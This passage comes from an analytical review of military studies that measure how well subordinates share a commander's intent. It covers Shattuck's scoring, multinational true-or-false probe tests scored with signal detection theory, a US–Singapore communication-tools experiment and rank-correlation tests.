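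Shattuck's view of what intent is for provides a better defence of the scoring. He treats intent as part of what he calls imparting presence. A commander cannot be everywhere, so he tries to give his subordinates a sense of himself that will guide them when he is absent. Shattuck says the commander should begin on the day he takes command, by telling them what he values and why, and by rewarding them accordingly. He should tell them what to do and usually let them choose the method, but make clear which methods are out of bounds. When there is time, he should explain both his decision and how he reached it, so that they learn how he reasons. He should also spend time with them socially, and learn which of them he can trust with more latitude and which need detailed instructions.

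Shattuck and Woods see this as an alternative to sending ever more information up and down the chain of command. They quote the historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that an organisation without enough information for its task can either learn to process more or arrange to need less. Subordinates who already think like their commander need less information from him.

If subordinates are meant to decide as the commander would in their place, it makes sense to count how often they do. The test was also fair in one important respect, because the commander and his subordinates worked from the same situation reports. He could not have expected different decisions merely because he had different information.

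Agreement also has practical value because other units are making plans at the same time. In Shattuck's account of Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his unit commanders an objective and an axis of advance, told them to reach the Suez Canal in 48 hours, and warned them not to ask for more men or vehicles. Once, an entire brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted allowing so much independence without strong control. Captain Baker's decision to block the river road might fit the colonel's intent and still be dangerous if a neighbouring company expects him on the hill and shells the road. Stewart accepts that Shattuck's approach promotes coordination but worries that it may also suppress the creativity of subordinates who fully understand the intent.

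This defence justifies the scoring but not everything the researchers conclude from it. A subordinate who found an unexpected solution within the space they recommend would still fail by their score. The figures on length of service also fit poorly with the idea of presence. If commanders impart it through long and frequent contact, officers with 21 months of service should have matched more often than those with a week. Shattuck could answer that the sample was too small, or that these commanders had not used their time well, and the results don't contradict either answer. So 34 percent is a reasonable but rough estimate of how often these subordinates would decide as their commander would and for good reasons, but a poor estimate of how often they would act within his intent.

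If the tapes survive, a researcher could settle much of the dispute without a new experiment. Judges would watch the 15 rejected responses and say whether each action, as described, would have achieved the purpose of the operation with consequences the battalion commander could accept. They would have his order and intent statement but would not know what response he had expected. The former battalion commanders who served as neutral observers may have formed opinions on this, but Shattuck and Woods say only that the observers' commentary was valuable. Approval of most of the 15 would show that the officers were hard to predict, while approval of only two or three would show that they could not act on an intent they had had a week to study.

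In a new test, each commander could write down several responses he would accept and several he would not before hearing from any subordinate. He could also respond to the same anomalies again some weeks later. If his two sets of answers agreed only 70 percent of the time, he could not reasonably expect a captain to agree with him more often.

Stewart, in his chapter for Stouffer and Farley, suggests also using the original material to compare each battalion's written order with the responses its commander expected. Some of those responses may have depended on expectations the commander never stated. A captain who had joined the battalion only a week earlier would have had to guess them, so his mismatch would be evidence about the order as much as about him.

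## True-or-false tests in a multinational headquarters, 2004 and 2006

Shattuck's test took two weeks of planning in each battalion and relied on one commander's opinion of each answer. In February 2004, researchers tried a quicker test on the staff of a whole headquarters. They worked with the commander to write a set of statements about his intent, then asked his staff which were true. Because the answers were fixed in advance, a persuasive explanation could not improve anyone's score, as it may have in Shattuck's test. But the new test didn't require anyone to make a decision, so Captain Adams, who could repeat the colonel's intent and still let the enemy column go by, might well have passed.

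### A headquarters in six countries

The test was part of Multinational Experiment 3, which US Joint Forces Command ran to develop a method called effects-based planning. Ordinarily, a staff develops several possible plans from strategic objectives, and the commander picks one. In effects-based planning, the staff produces a single plan by listing the effects the commander wants, looking for actions that would bring them about, and revising both when an action might have unwanted side effects. The number of possible combinations of effects and actions grows quickly, so the planners need to know the commander's intent to decide which ones to drop.

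*Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) describes two groups that went through the same planning process at the same time. One was a coalition headquarters of about 64 people in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States, linked by a secure computer network. The other was a NATO staff of about 48 in a single building. Both groups worked 12 hours a day, five days a week, for two weeks.

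On the first day of planning, it became clear that the Germans expected the commander to give some high-level guidance, the British expected him to be closely involved, and the Americans expected something in between. His first guidance repeated the strategic objectives without saying which effects he wanted, so the staff had to work these out for themselves. By the fourth day they were changing the procedures. At the end, neither headquarters could produce the order that the process was meant to lead to.

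### Writing the statements

Farrell, a Canadian defence scientist, and Andrew Leggatt, a researcher at the British company BAE Systems, each reported on the true-or-false test. Keith Stewart describes Leggatt's study in his chapter for Stouffer and Farley. The commander, a US Marine Corps major-general, helped word the probe statements. On each of four days, he chose from a pool of 15 the six statements he thought best reflected his intent. The staff marked each statement true or false and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 7 (total confidence).

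The statements did not repeat the published guidance word for word, so people could not answer just by recognising a phrase. Farrell doesn't reproduce any of them, but for the company on the hill, a true statement might be "If the company cannot hold both, the colonel would give up the hill to keep the bridge open", and a false one might be "The company may shell the village if the enemy is hiding there."

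The method came from research on situational awareness, which is what people know about the events around them. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, describes a forerunner from February 2003, in which 58 players in five countries judged statements about a fictional crisis. One statement was that the commander of an air force had recently resigned over corruption charges.

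Such statements are hard to write because readers can often spot a false one made by adding "not" to a true one. The researchers therefore asked people who knew nothing of the scenario to guess which statements were true, and reworded any they could guess correctly from the wording. A German analyst checked that non-native English speakers would understand the statements, and an intelligence specialist checked that they mattered to the operation. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, later used the same kind of test in a US–Singapore experiment on communication tools.

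Only the commander can say whether a statement about his intent is true, whereas others can verify a statement about a resignation. He may never have considered the question until a researcher asked him, or he may change his mind later in the week. The general chose the statements each day, which made the second problem less likely.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers, but it mixes up what people know with how readily they answer "true". Someone who answers "true" every time will accept every true statement without understanding any of them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for experiments on vision, separates the two. It sorts answers into four kinds:

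| | Answer: "true" | Answer: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Hit | Miss |
| The statement is false | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of true statements that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false statements they accept. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2017) explain the theory behind these scores in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*. Each statement seems right to the person to some degree. True statements usually seem more right than false ones, but some false statements seem more right than some true ones. The person accepts every statement that seems right enough to pass a cut-off and rejects the rest.

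Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two sets, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its average.

Suppose a captain judges 20 true and 20 false statements about the colonel's intent. She accepts 14 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones, so her hit rate is 70 percent and her false alarm rate is 30 percent. Her d′ is *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.30), or 0.524 − (−0.524), which is about 1.05. If she were only guessing, she would accept true and false statements about equally often, and her d′ would be close to 0.

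Bias depends on where she puts the cut-off. One common measure is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The captain, who leans neither way, has a *c* of 0. The value is positive for cautious people, who tend to answer "false" when unsure, and negative for accepting people, who tend to answer "true". McGuinness reports a related measure, β, which equals e to the power of *c* × d′ and is above 1 for cautious people and below 1 for accepting ones.

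The next table compares the captain with two invented officers who can tell true from false about as well as she can but have different leanings.

| Officer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* | Correct, if half the statements are true | Correct, if five in six are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 67.5% | 56% |
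| Accepting | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% | 79% |

When most of the statements are true, an officer who tends to accept statements as true seems to understand far more than a cautious officer who is equally good at telling true from false.

Something similar happened in the 2003 experiment, where one national team accepted 81 percent of the true statements and the other four averaged 68 percent. But that team also accepted 45 percent of the false ones, the highest false alarm rate of any team. Its β was 0.7, so it leaned towards answering "true". The five teams' average d′ ranged only from 1.1 to 1.3, and McGuinness concluded that no nation was better than another at telling true statements from false.

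The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of statements follow normal curves with the same spread. Edgar and colleagues find the normal curve plausible but doubt that the spreads are equal. They generally use measures that require neither assumption.

The small number of statements is a bigger problem for judging individuals. If half of the 24 statements used in 2004 were true and half false, someone with the captain's hit and false alarm rates would have a 95 percent interval for d′ of about 0 to 2.1. The test was therefore too short to rank individuals, though it could compare groups.

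### Lower scores with the same confidence

Leggatt found that staff in the non-English-speaking countries had significantly lower sensitivity than staff at the other locations, which did not differ from one another. He attributed the gap to language. Yet the staff who scored lower were just as confident in their answers as everyone else.

If the French and German staff had felt unsure, they could have sent the general a question. Their confidence ratings suggest that they didn't realise they needed to.

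Stewart points out that they may have misunderstood the general's guidance, the probe statements, or both. If they misunderstood only the statements, the problem was with the test and may not have affected their planning. He also suggests they may have understood the words but missed some of the implicit intent, which is harder to pick up in a second language.

The players in the 2003 experiment included non-native speakers of English, and all the national teams had similar sensitivity, so working in a second language doesn't always lower scores on this kind of test. The 2004 statements may have been harder to read, or a commander's intent may be harder to grasp in a second language than facts about a crisis.

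Inexperience is a less likely explanation. According to Farrell, the Americans knew effects-based planning well and their partners hardly knew it. But those partners included the Australians, British and Canadians, who did as well as the Americans.

National habits are harder to rule out. Farrell names only two non-English-speaking countries, France and Germany, and the Germans expected the commander to be less closely involved than the British did. Researchers could have isolated the effect of language by giving half of the French and German staff the probes in their own language. If that half had scored as well as the other nationalities, the language of the test would have explained the lower scores.

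### Why being close to the commander helped

Leggatt also compared the functional groups, such as plans, logistics and knowledge management. Each had members in several countries, so he could study organisational closeness to the commander separately from geographic distance. The organisationally closer groups had higher sensitivity, and the best group was also the most confident.

All the groups recognised true statements equally well, but the closer groups did better overall because they rejected more of the false ones. Leggatt concluded that the closer groups were more cautious and tended to reject a statement when they weren't sure.

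Caution alone cannot explain this result. In the table above, the cautious officer accepts half as many false statements as the neutral one, but he also accepts fewer true ones. The closer groups accepted no fewer true statements. Suppose one group accepts 70 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones, while a closer group accepts 70 percent and 15 percent. The closer group's d′ is then 1.56 instead of 1.05, so it knows more. Its *c* is also higher, at 0.26 instead of 0, so it looks more cautious.

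It may not have become more cautious. Edgar and colleagues explain that a measured bias can change even when a person's cut-off stays the same. If people near the commander hear enough to make false statements sound wrong, more of those statements will fall below the same cut-off, which would produce the result Leggatt found.

Stewart suggests that false statements, rather than true ones, separated the groups because commanders' orders say what they want and seldom what they don't want. An officer who has only read the order can recognise a true statement but has to infer that the colonel would not accept shells on the village. If Stewart is right, the people close to the general understood his implicit intent better. That would also be a reason to put anti-goals into intent statements, since they would give everyone else some of the same knowledge.

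He would like to know what the false statements were about. Some may have described outcomes the general wanted to avoid, and others may only have described things he cared little about. Anti-goals would help mainly with the first kind.

Closeness to the commander may not have caused the better scores, either. The groups around a commander may get more able or more senior officers, who would have done better in any group. Researchers could check this by moving some people between groups halfway through and seeing whether their scores changed.

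### Seventy percent correct

Farrell reported the same test as the percentage of correct answers. The staff averaged 70 percent, compared with the 50 percent he expected from guessing, and their confidence ratings averaged about 5 out of 7. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed significantly over the four days.

The staff clearly knew something about the general's intent, but the 50 percent baseline holds only for people who guess evenly between "true" and "false". Each day's six statements mixed true and false ones, but not necessarily three of each. On a day with five true statements, someone who answered "true" every time would score 83 percent. Leggatt's use of signal detection theory avoids this problem.

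The two researchers also disagree about how many people responded. Leggatt reports that 105 people completed all four sets of statements. Farrell says that only the coalition headquarters answered them, and he puts its staff at about 64. Stewart thinks the British and Canadian teams probably analysed different sets of data.

The two headquarters together had about 112 people, so Leggatt's figure would make sense if most of the NATO staff had taken part too. But that would contradict Farrell, who also lists the two headquarters as having different missions. If the NATO officers had taken part, they would have been judging statements about the intent of a commander they weren't working for.

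Leggatt and Farrell also disagree about what the statements covered. Leggatt said they mixed explicit and implicit intent. Farrell thought they dealt only with explicit intent, and he reports a general consensus that they did not test implicit intent enough. Different data sets could explain this only if the two men also had different statements. If Farrell is right, Leggatt's main result may simply mean that the groups close to the general paid more attention to his guidance.

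### How consistent the groups thought they were

Farrell also used a less direct measure. He divided the headquarters into five groups: the command group, the planners, the operators, the intelligence and information staff, and the knowledge managers. Each group rated, on a seven-point scale, how consistent the other four groups' actions were with its own and then with the commander's intent. He reasoned that people who share an intent should see one another's actions as fitting together.

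Farrell converted the ratings into percentages. In the coalition headquarters, consistency with the commander's intent started at 70 percent and was between 66 and 69 percent on the four later occasions. Consistency with a group's own actions was lower, at 62 to 64 percent. The NATO staff, who worked in one building, rated consistency with the commander's intent no higher, at 65 to 66 percent.

Farrell called scores below 70 percent low, those from 70 to 80 percent medium and those above 80 percent high. He admitted that these ranges "are arbitrary and need to be validated". If his conversion was linear, 66 to 70 percent corresponds to an average rating of about 5 out of 7, where 7 means "totally consistent". Another researcher could reasonably have called that fairly good.

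People can also agree with one another and all misunderstand the commander's intent. If three company commanders wrongly believe that the hill matters more than the bridge, they will judge one another's actions consistent with the colonel's intent. The word "action" was another problem, because it had a technical meaning in effects-based planning and some people may have thought the question used it in that sense.

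The command group usually saw the staff's actions as highly consistent with its own and with the commander's intent, while the operators often rated their colleagues at 50 percent or below. A general who asked only his command group would have concluded that everyone understood him. The commanders in Beausang's study, who put less effort into explaining their intent over the months, may have been misled in the same way.

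Farrell tried two further measures. For the first, observers were supposed to watch for questions and body language during the commander's briefings, but the briefings were one-way and the staff stared at their screens. The second was how often the organisers had to step in. They did so often, which he took as a sign of low common intent, although he acknowledged that the interventions might themselves have caused the confusion.

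He concluded that three of his four measures placed common intent between low and medium. Their agreement means little because he chose the ranges for the consistency ratings himself, counted 70 percent correct as "low to medium" since it lies less than halfway from 50 to 100, and had only a partial record of the interventions.

### The follow-up in 2006

Farrell and his colleagues measured common intent again in Multinational Experiment 4. According to Vanguard, a Canadian defence magazine, eight nations and a NATO contingent were due to take part between 27 February and 17 March 2006. AFCEA's *Effects-Based Approach Reshapes Strategic Landscape* describes a scenario based on operations in Afghanistan. The experiment again had one headquarters in a single place and another spread over several.

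This time, observers and analysts attended staff meetings and rated how well each group understood the commander's orders and guidance. The ratings generally rose during the experiment, and the headquarters whose staff worked in one place was rated higher in five of the six measurements. The staff also rated how consistent their colleagues' actions were. Those ratings rose over the three weeks too, and were higher in the same headquarters. Farrell took the rise as a sign that implicit intent takes time to develop, as Pigeau and McCann would expect.

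The observers and the staff reported the same pattern, which is encouraging, but nobody in this part of the study had to show what they understood. A British team used Leggatt's probes in the same experiment, but Stewart did not have its results when he wrote his review.

Stewart wonders how much the observers' ratings depended on their own understanding of the orders. The observers may also have found it easier to judge understanding when staff were together in a room than when they worked over a network. In 2004, observers could tell nothing from watching people at their screens. If this was also true in 2006, the staff who were spread out might have received lower ratings even if they understood just as much.

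The five-to-one result is also weaker than it looks. If the two headquarters had been equally good and the six measurements independent, chance alone would have put a given headquarters ahead on at least five of them 11 percent of the time. But the measurements were not independent, because they all came from the same two groups of people. A headquarters with a better chief of staff might have led throughout for that reason alone.

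The 2004 results don't support either finding. Scores and ratings in the coalition headquarters stayed flat or fell slightly over the two weeks, and the NATO staff did not give higher ratings for consistency with the commander's intent. The third week in 2006 may explain the difference, or the planning may have gone better that year. In 2004 the planning method changed while the staff were trying to share an intent.

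Neither experiment can isolate the effect of distance. Farrell lists 18 factors that could have confounded the 2004 comparison between the two headquarters. Compared with the Americans, the NATO staff knew one another and their command group better, which should have helped them, but had fewer people and less experience with the planning method, which should have held them back. The two headquarters also worked different hours and carried out the planning differently. Equal ratings could therefore hide an advantage of working in one place.

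### How much common intent is enough

Even if the measurement were perfect, a commander would not know whether 70 percent is good. Stewart notes that no validated standard exists, so any claim that a headquarters has enough common intent is arbitrary. Farrell raised the same question after the 2006 experiment. The answer probably depends on the task. A staff coordinating artillery with moving troops may need to agree on much more than one planning where to build schools.

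The 2004 experiment could not show how much understanding is enough, because both headquarters failed to produce the final order. Researchers would need probe scores from headquarters that succeed as well as from ones that fail. Farrell still described common intent as a robust way to measure a team's effectiveness in a complex setting. He had shown that researchers could collect such measurements during a large exercise, but he had no evidence that teams with higher scores plan better.

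Researchers could make the probe scores easier to interpret without waiting for more experiments on this scale. They could give the same statements to outsiders who know nothing about the operation, officers who have read only the written guidance, and the commander's deputy. The outsiders' score would show how well people can guess the answers from the wording, as it did in 2003. The officers' score would show how well people can answer from the written guidance alone, which would help to settle whether the statements tested implicit intent. If the deputy, who talks to the commander every day, got only 80 percent right, 70 percent would be a respectable score for a planner in another country.

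## The US–Singapore experiment on communication tools, 2006

In October 2006, researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and the Singapore Armed Forces tested whether better communication software would help a staff understand its commander. They tried to change mainly the software, whereas the multinational experiments compared headquarters that differed in many ways at once.

Thomas and colleagues describe a peace-enforcement scenario in which forces from the fictional country of Middleland had invaded Jurongland and seized a naval facility. A coalition headquarters with 25 positions commanded two brigade staffs with 12 positions each. Most of the players were Singaporean soldiers, and a few were Americans. In the first run they had text chat, email and a shared drive, and people in the same place could also meet face to face. In the second run, a largely different group also had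 internet telephony, video conferencing, shared maps and whiteboards, and documents that several people could edit together. Six American soldiers took part in both runs, in different positions.

The players judged eight probe statements true or false at the start of each run, eight at the midpoint and eight at the end, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. One true statement was "The Commander wants the positive activities of the military to receive media attention". One false statement was "The Commander's main objective is to capture the territory of Jurongland". The researchers expected the second staff to have a higher d′, or sensitivity. McGuinness had suggested in 2004 that sharing more information would raise sensitivity by giving everyone a more complete picture.

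### Lower scores with better tools

The opposite happened. The staff with basic tools had an average d′ of 1.35, and the staff with the full set had 0.49. For someone who leans neither towards "true" nor towards "false", the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. This gives about 75 percent for the first staff and 60 percent for the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

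These averages cover only the people who completed all three sets, 21 in the first run and 23 in the second, out of 49 positions in each. Thomas and colleagues compared the two groups with an analysis of variance and obtained F(1,43) = 14.858. If the 44 people were independent and the groups equally good, chance would produce a value that large less than once in 2,000 tries.

The reported standard deviations, 0.16 and 0.10, cannot be right. If individual scores varied so little, F would be over 450. Chance alone would also spread the scores more widely, because it moves a person's d′ by half a point or more on a test of 24 statements. The figures are probably standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average. F would then be about 20, much closer to the reported value but not equal to it. The reported F implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.74 and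 that the 95 percent interval for the gap between the staffs runs from 0.4 to 1.3. If one member of each staff were picked at random, the one from the weaker staff would have the higher score about one time in five.

The size of the gap is less certain than this interval implies. The researchers' conference slides also list the percentage of correct answers, which was 77% for the first staff and 70% for the second. This 7-point gap is about half of what the d′ scores suggest. If the margins printed beside the percentages are standard errors, the interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 15 points, so chance could explain the difference.

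The 70 percent is also hard to reconcile with a d′ of 0.49. Of the 24 statements, 14 were true and 10 false. With that mix, a person with a d′ of 0.49 could expect to judge at most about 62 percent correctly, however strongly they leaned towards answering "true". An average of individual d′ scores need not match an average percentage exactly, but this discrepancy is large.

One possible cause is how the researchers handled perfect scores. The formula for d′ gives no finite value when someone accepts no false statements, so they replaced a false alarm rate of 0 with 0.01. With ten false statements, an officer who rejects all ten scores about 1.0 higher than one who rejects nine and does equally well on the true statements. A single answer can therefore change an officer's score by more than the gap between the two staffs. Edgar and colleagues, who developed this kind of test, warn that such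 corrections affect d′ and regard 20 statements as the absolute minimum. The experiment just met that minimum, since four of the eight statements in the last set were repeats.

### As confident as the better staff

The two staffs did not differ significantly in confidence, so the second staff as a whole seems not to have known that it was doing worse. Leggatt found the same thing in 2004 among the lower-scoring staff.

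The team averages in the slides make the mismatch look worse. In the second run, the headquarters and one brigade averaged between 5.5 and 6.0 out of 7 at every stage, higher than any team in the first run. Only the other brigade had doubts, averaging between 3.7 and 4.5. Having maps, video and documents on screen may make people feel well informed even if they have not understood them. Edgar and colleagues point out that people may act on how aware they believe they are.

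But comparing two groups' confidence is a weak test of whether people recognize the gaps in their knowledge. One person may give a 5 to the same level of confidence that another gives a 6, and neither staff could see how the other was doing. In the 2003 experiment that McGuinness describes, the least confident national team was about as accurate as the rest.

A better check is whether each person was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. McGuinness calls such a person well calibrated. The players in 2006 rated their confidence in every answer, so the researchers had the data for this check, but they reported only averages. If members of the second staff had rated their wrong answers 3 and their right ones 6, they would have known quite well which points to ask about.

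### Knowing the commander and knowing the situation

Thomas and colleagues treat commander's intent and situation awareness as interchangeable. They argue that intent drives awareness, since a staff begins an operation with some idea of its goals and interprets events with those goals in mind. In their slides, however, they define the two separately, with intent as what the force must do and the conditions it must meet to succeed, and awareness as knowledge of the present environment.

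For the company on the hill, "An enemy column is on the river road" is a statement about the situation, and "The colonel would give up the hill to keep the bridge open" is a statement about intent. Captain Cole, who wrongly thought the column was coming for him, could still have judged the statement about intent correctly. In 2004, Farrell had distinguished the shared forms of the two, which he called shared awareness and common intent. For him, people have shared awareness when they see the environment and the intent in similar ways, and common intent when they have similar expectations and values, which shape what each of them notices.

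Keith Stewart noticed the problem when he reviewed the experiment for Stouffer and Farley, but he couldn't tell how many of the probes dealt with intent, because the paper includes only two. The slides list all 24. Sorted by subject, with repeated statements counted each time, they divide roughly like this:

| Subject of the statement | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander wanted or gave priority to | 9 | 4 | 13 |
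| Facts, assigned tasks and rules | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The false statements about facts and tasks included one blaming Middleland's forces for a beer truck explosion and one giving a brigade the wrong task. Most of the false statements were of this kind, so the false alarm rate mainly measured whether people were keeping up with events and orders. The hit rate mainly measured whether they knew what the commander wanted.

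An officer who knew the commander's wishes perfectly but guessed at everything else would have a d′ of about 1.4. An officer who knew every fact, task and rule but guessed at the commander's wishes would have a d′ of about 1.0, twice the second staff's average. The scores therefore cannot show whether the second staff misunderstood its commander or had lost track of the operation.

A combined score has some use, because an officer needs to understand both the situation and the commander's intent to act well. Several of Shattuck's company commanders failed because they misjudged the battle. But a study of communication tools has a particular reason to score the two separately, since shared maps should mainly help officers understand the situation, while talking to the commander should mainly help them understand his intent.

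The answers are also open to question. In 2004 the general helped write the statements, but in 2006 the researchers wrote their own from the scenario documents and a briefing by the team that ran the experiment. They then updated the statements by watching the commander's meetings, chat and email. They don't report asking either commander to confirm the answers.

The two runs had different commanders, but the slides contain only one list of statements. One statement counted as true was that the commander would use a show of force if evacuations led to more violence, and two sensible commanders could easily disagree about that. If both staffs judged this list, some people may have been marked wrong even though they understood their own commander correctly. If the researchers adapted the statements to each commander, the staffs took different tests, and one may have been harder.

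A few of the false statements were probably too easy. One said that the commander did not regard basic human rights as a priority, which almost anyone would reject in a peace operation. Others were hard because they seemed to fit what the commander wanted. He wanted media attention for the military's positive activities, yet players were supposed to reject the statement that media credit for recapturing the naval facility would fit his intent. Thomas and colleagues do not mention testing the statements on outsiders first, as the researchers had in 2003.

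### What else differed between the staffs

Even if the scores were exact, the software would be only one of several possible explanations for them. In the first run, 67 percent of the players had served in peacekeeping or similar operations. In the second, 18 percent of those who answered the question had done so, and the share would be only 38 percent even if all 12 people who did not answer had such experience. Experienced peacekeepers could have scored well without listening to this commander, because they would already know that a commander in such an operation probably wants to share information with aid organisations, which was one of the true statements.

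The commanders also worked differently. Observers thought the first had a stronger presence in his headquarters, and he gave his brigades tasks directly. The second involved his staff more and pressed them to use every feature of the software. Thomas and colleagues suggest this may have overwhelmed his staff. Signal officers in the second run sometimes followed up to eight chats on one screen. However, some expert observers were impressed by how well the staff used the tools.

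The first commander also appointed a crisis manager, whose sole job was to make sure that everyone in the headquarters and the brigades understood the intent. This officer met different parts of the staff in person and emailed the brigade commanders. The appointment could account for much of the gap, because it directly addressed what the researchers were trying to measure. If it was a response to the poor tools, it was part of their effect, since a staff with video and shared documents might not have seen the need, but if this commander would have made it anyway, it was unrelated to the software.

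The researchers also gave some members of the second staff feedback on how their team was communicating, so the tools were not the only planned difference between the two staffs. The feedback should have helped the second staff, as should the six Americans who had already played the scenario once.

Other research gives some support to the idea that more communication can leave people less well informed. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016) studied a two-week US-led exercise in which 213 people exchanged more than 19,000 emails. It tested situation awareness in a division headquarters and two brigades, and found that people who sent more email tended to know less about what was going on. Writing so much may have left them less time to follow events, or confused people may have sent more questions. The paper also cites a laboratory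 study in which giving people more relevant information did not improve their performance and lowered their ratings of their own awareness. Neither study tested whether people understood a commander's intent.

### One staff against another

The F test treats the 44 players as independent, but they belonged to only two staffs. Shattuck's study had the same problem to a lesser degree, with four battalions. With 200 people in each staff, the researchers would have measured the gap between the two staffs more precisely, but they would have known no more about its cause.

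The researchers needed more staffs. If staffs with identical tools varied in average d′ with a standard deviation of 0.4, because some had better commanders or more experienced officers, two staffs of this size would differ by 0.86 or more about one time in six. The real variation is unknown. The five national teams in 2003 differed by only about 0.2, which makes 0.86 look large, but they were working together on a single problem.

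If each staff had played two scenarios, one with each set of tools, many of the differences between people would not have affected the comparison. Half the staffs would have had to start with the basic tools and half with the full set, so that practice did not favour either set.

Thomas and colleagues conclude only that extra technology is not a solution in itself. Their result does not show that the tools did harm or failed to help, since the second staff might have scored even lower without them. If the scores are roughly right, any help the tools gave was too small to make up for the other differences between the two staffs.

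## Tests that ask subordinates to rank options or commanders to judge orders

In a ranking test, the researcher describes an event, lists several possible responses, and asks the leader and the subordinate to rank them separately. If the two rankings agree closely, the researcher concludes that the subordinate understood the intent. This is closer to a decision in the field than a true-or-false test is, since an officer could judge every statement about the colonel's intent correctly and still not know what to do about an enemy column. As in the true-or-false tests, the leader's ranking sets the correct answers in advance. The event can be one that the plan did not foresee, as in Shattuck's test, but each event takes only minutes.

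### How rank correlation works

Suppose the researcher asks the colonel and his three captains to rank four responses to the empty hill and the column on the river road, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Response | Colonel | Baker | Cole | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the hill and stop the column with artillery | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave one platoon on the hill and block the river road | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
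| Wait on the hill for new orders | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dig in on the hill and hold fire | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Rank correlation with the colonel** | | **0.8** | **0.2** | **−1** |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, named after the British psychologist Charles Spearman. If neither list contains ties, it is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of options and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of an option. Identical lists give 1, opposite lists give −1, and lists with no overall relationship give 0. With four options, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/10.

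Captain Baker has swapped only the colonel's first two choices. His ranks differ from the colonel's by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* is 0.8. Captain Adams wants above all to avoid drawing fire onto the hill, and her list is the colonel's in reverse. Her ranks differ from his by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 20 and *r* is −1.

Captain Cole thinks the column is coming to attack him, so he wants to keep his whole company on the hill. His first choice is the same as the colonel's, but he ranks digging in second and blocking the road last, and his *r* is only 0.2. A researcher who looked only at first choices would conclude that Cole understood the colonel's intent and Baker did not. The full rankings put Baker well ahead, which seems right, because Baker is trying to save the bridge.

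But the formula gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top. An officer who reversed the colonel's last two choices would also score 0.8, although he would do exactly what the colonel wanted. Ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. The colonel may think the first two almost equally good and the fourth a disaster.

A ranking also does not show which options fall within the commander's intent. Stewart argues in his chapter for Stouffer and Farley that researchers need to know whether subordinates can tell which courses of action do. The colonel could show which options are acceptable by drawing a line across his list. If he drew it below the second option, Baker would have ranked both acceptable responses above both unacceptable ones, and his disagreement with the colonel would hardly matter.

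A single event is weak evidence about one officer. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those give an *r* of at least 0.8, so someone who ranked at random would do as well as Baker one time in six. Over ten unrelated events, a random ranker's average *r* would exceed 0.3 only about one time in 20.

Even a high average does not prove that an officer understood this commander, because most trained officers would rank some responses near the bottom without reading the order. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group of officers who have not seen the intent statement or have seen a different one.

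### Stating values or preferred actions

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, compared two types of intent statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One type set out the values by which subordinates should prioritise actions, while the other prescribed the commander's preference for specific actions. The researchers used the rank correlation between commander and subordinates to measure how similarly they interpreted the intent. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced closer agreement about which actions were best.

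This fits Shattuck's argument against putting a method in the intent statement. Suppose the colonel writes, "Use artillery first, and leave the hill only if it fails." His captains can rank those two actions, but the sentence is little help if the guns run out of ammunition and a local farmer offers to flood the road. If the colonel instead writes that the bridge matters more than the hill, and the villagers' safety more than either, the captains have some basis for ranking an option he never considered.

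The comparison also partly addresses the common-sense problem. General knowledge of police work should help both groups about equally, so if the groups were otherwise alike, the statements are the most likely reason for the difference.

Some of the advantage may depend on how the commander forms his preferences. If he works out his ranking from the values in the statement, subordinates who have those values can repeat the calculation. Real commanders may be less consistent. A colonel might write that the bridge is the top priority and then, faced with an actual column, refuse to risk a platoon for it. His captains would have understood the statement but ranked the options differently than he did.

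Winner and colleagues also concluded that making values explicit improved subordinates' adaptability. Agreement on a list matters only as a means to adaptability. But a statement of values could improve both without the first causing the second. For instance, it might make people think harder about what the mission is for. A stronger test of the agreement measure would check whether, among subordinates who had read the same statement, those who agreed more with the commander also adapted better.

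Their result is still among the more useful in this field because they varied the content of the intent statement, which neither Klein nor Shattuck did. The main doubt is how well a result from a simulated police task applies to a battalion, where officers also have a full operation order, years of shared training and a commander they can question.

### Three subordinates who agreed with one another

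Peter Murphy had tried a ranking test with commanders several years earlier, during the Australian Army's Headline 2000 experiment, where he also surveyed officers about the contents of intent statements. The participants included brigade commanders and their subordinate battle group commanders.

Murphy gave the officers one-sentence descriptions of events from the same fictional operation that were not due to happen in the exercise. This was sensible because the officers already knew the operation and the commander's intent, but could not have anticipated the events or already dealt with them. For each event, the officers independently ranked four possible reactions.

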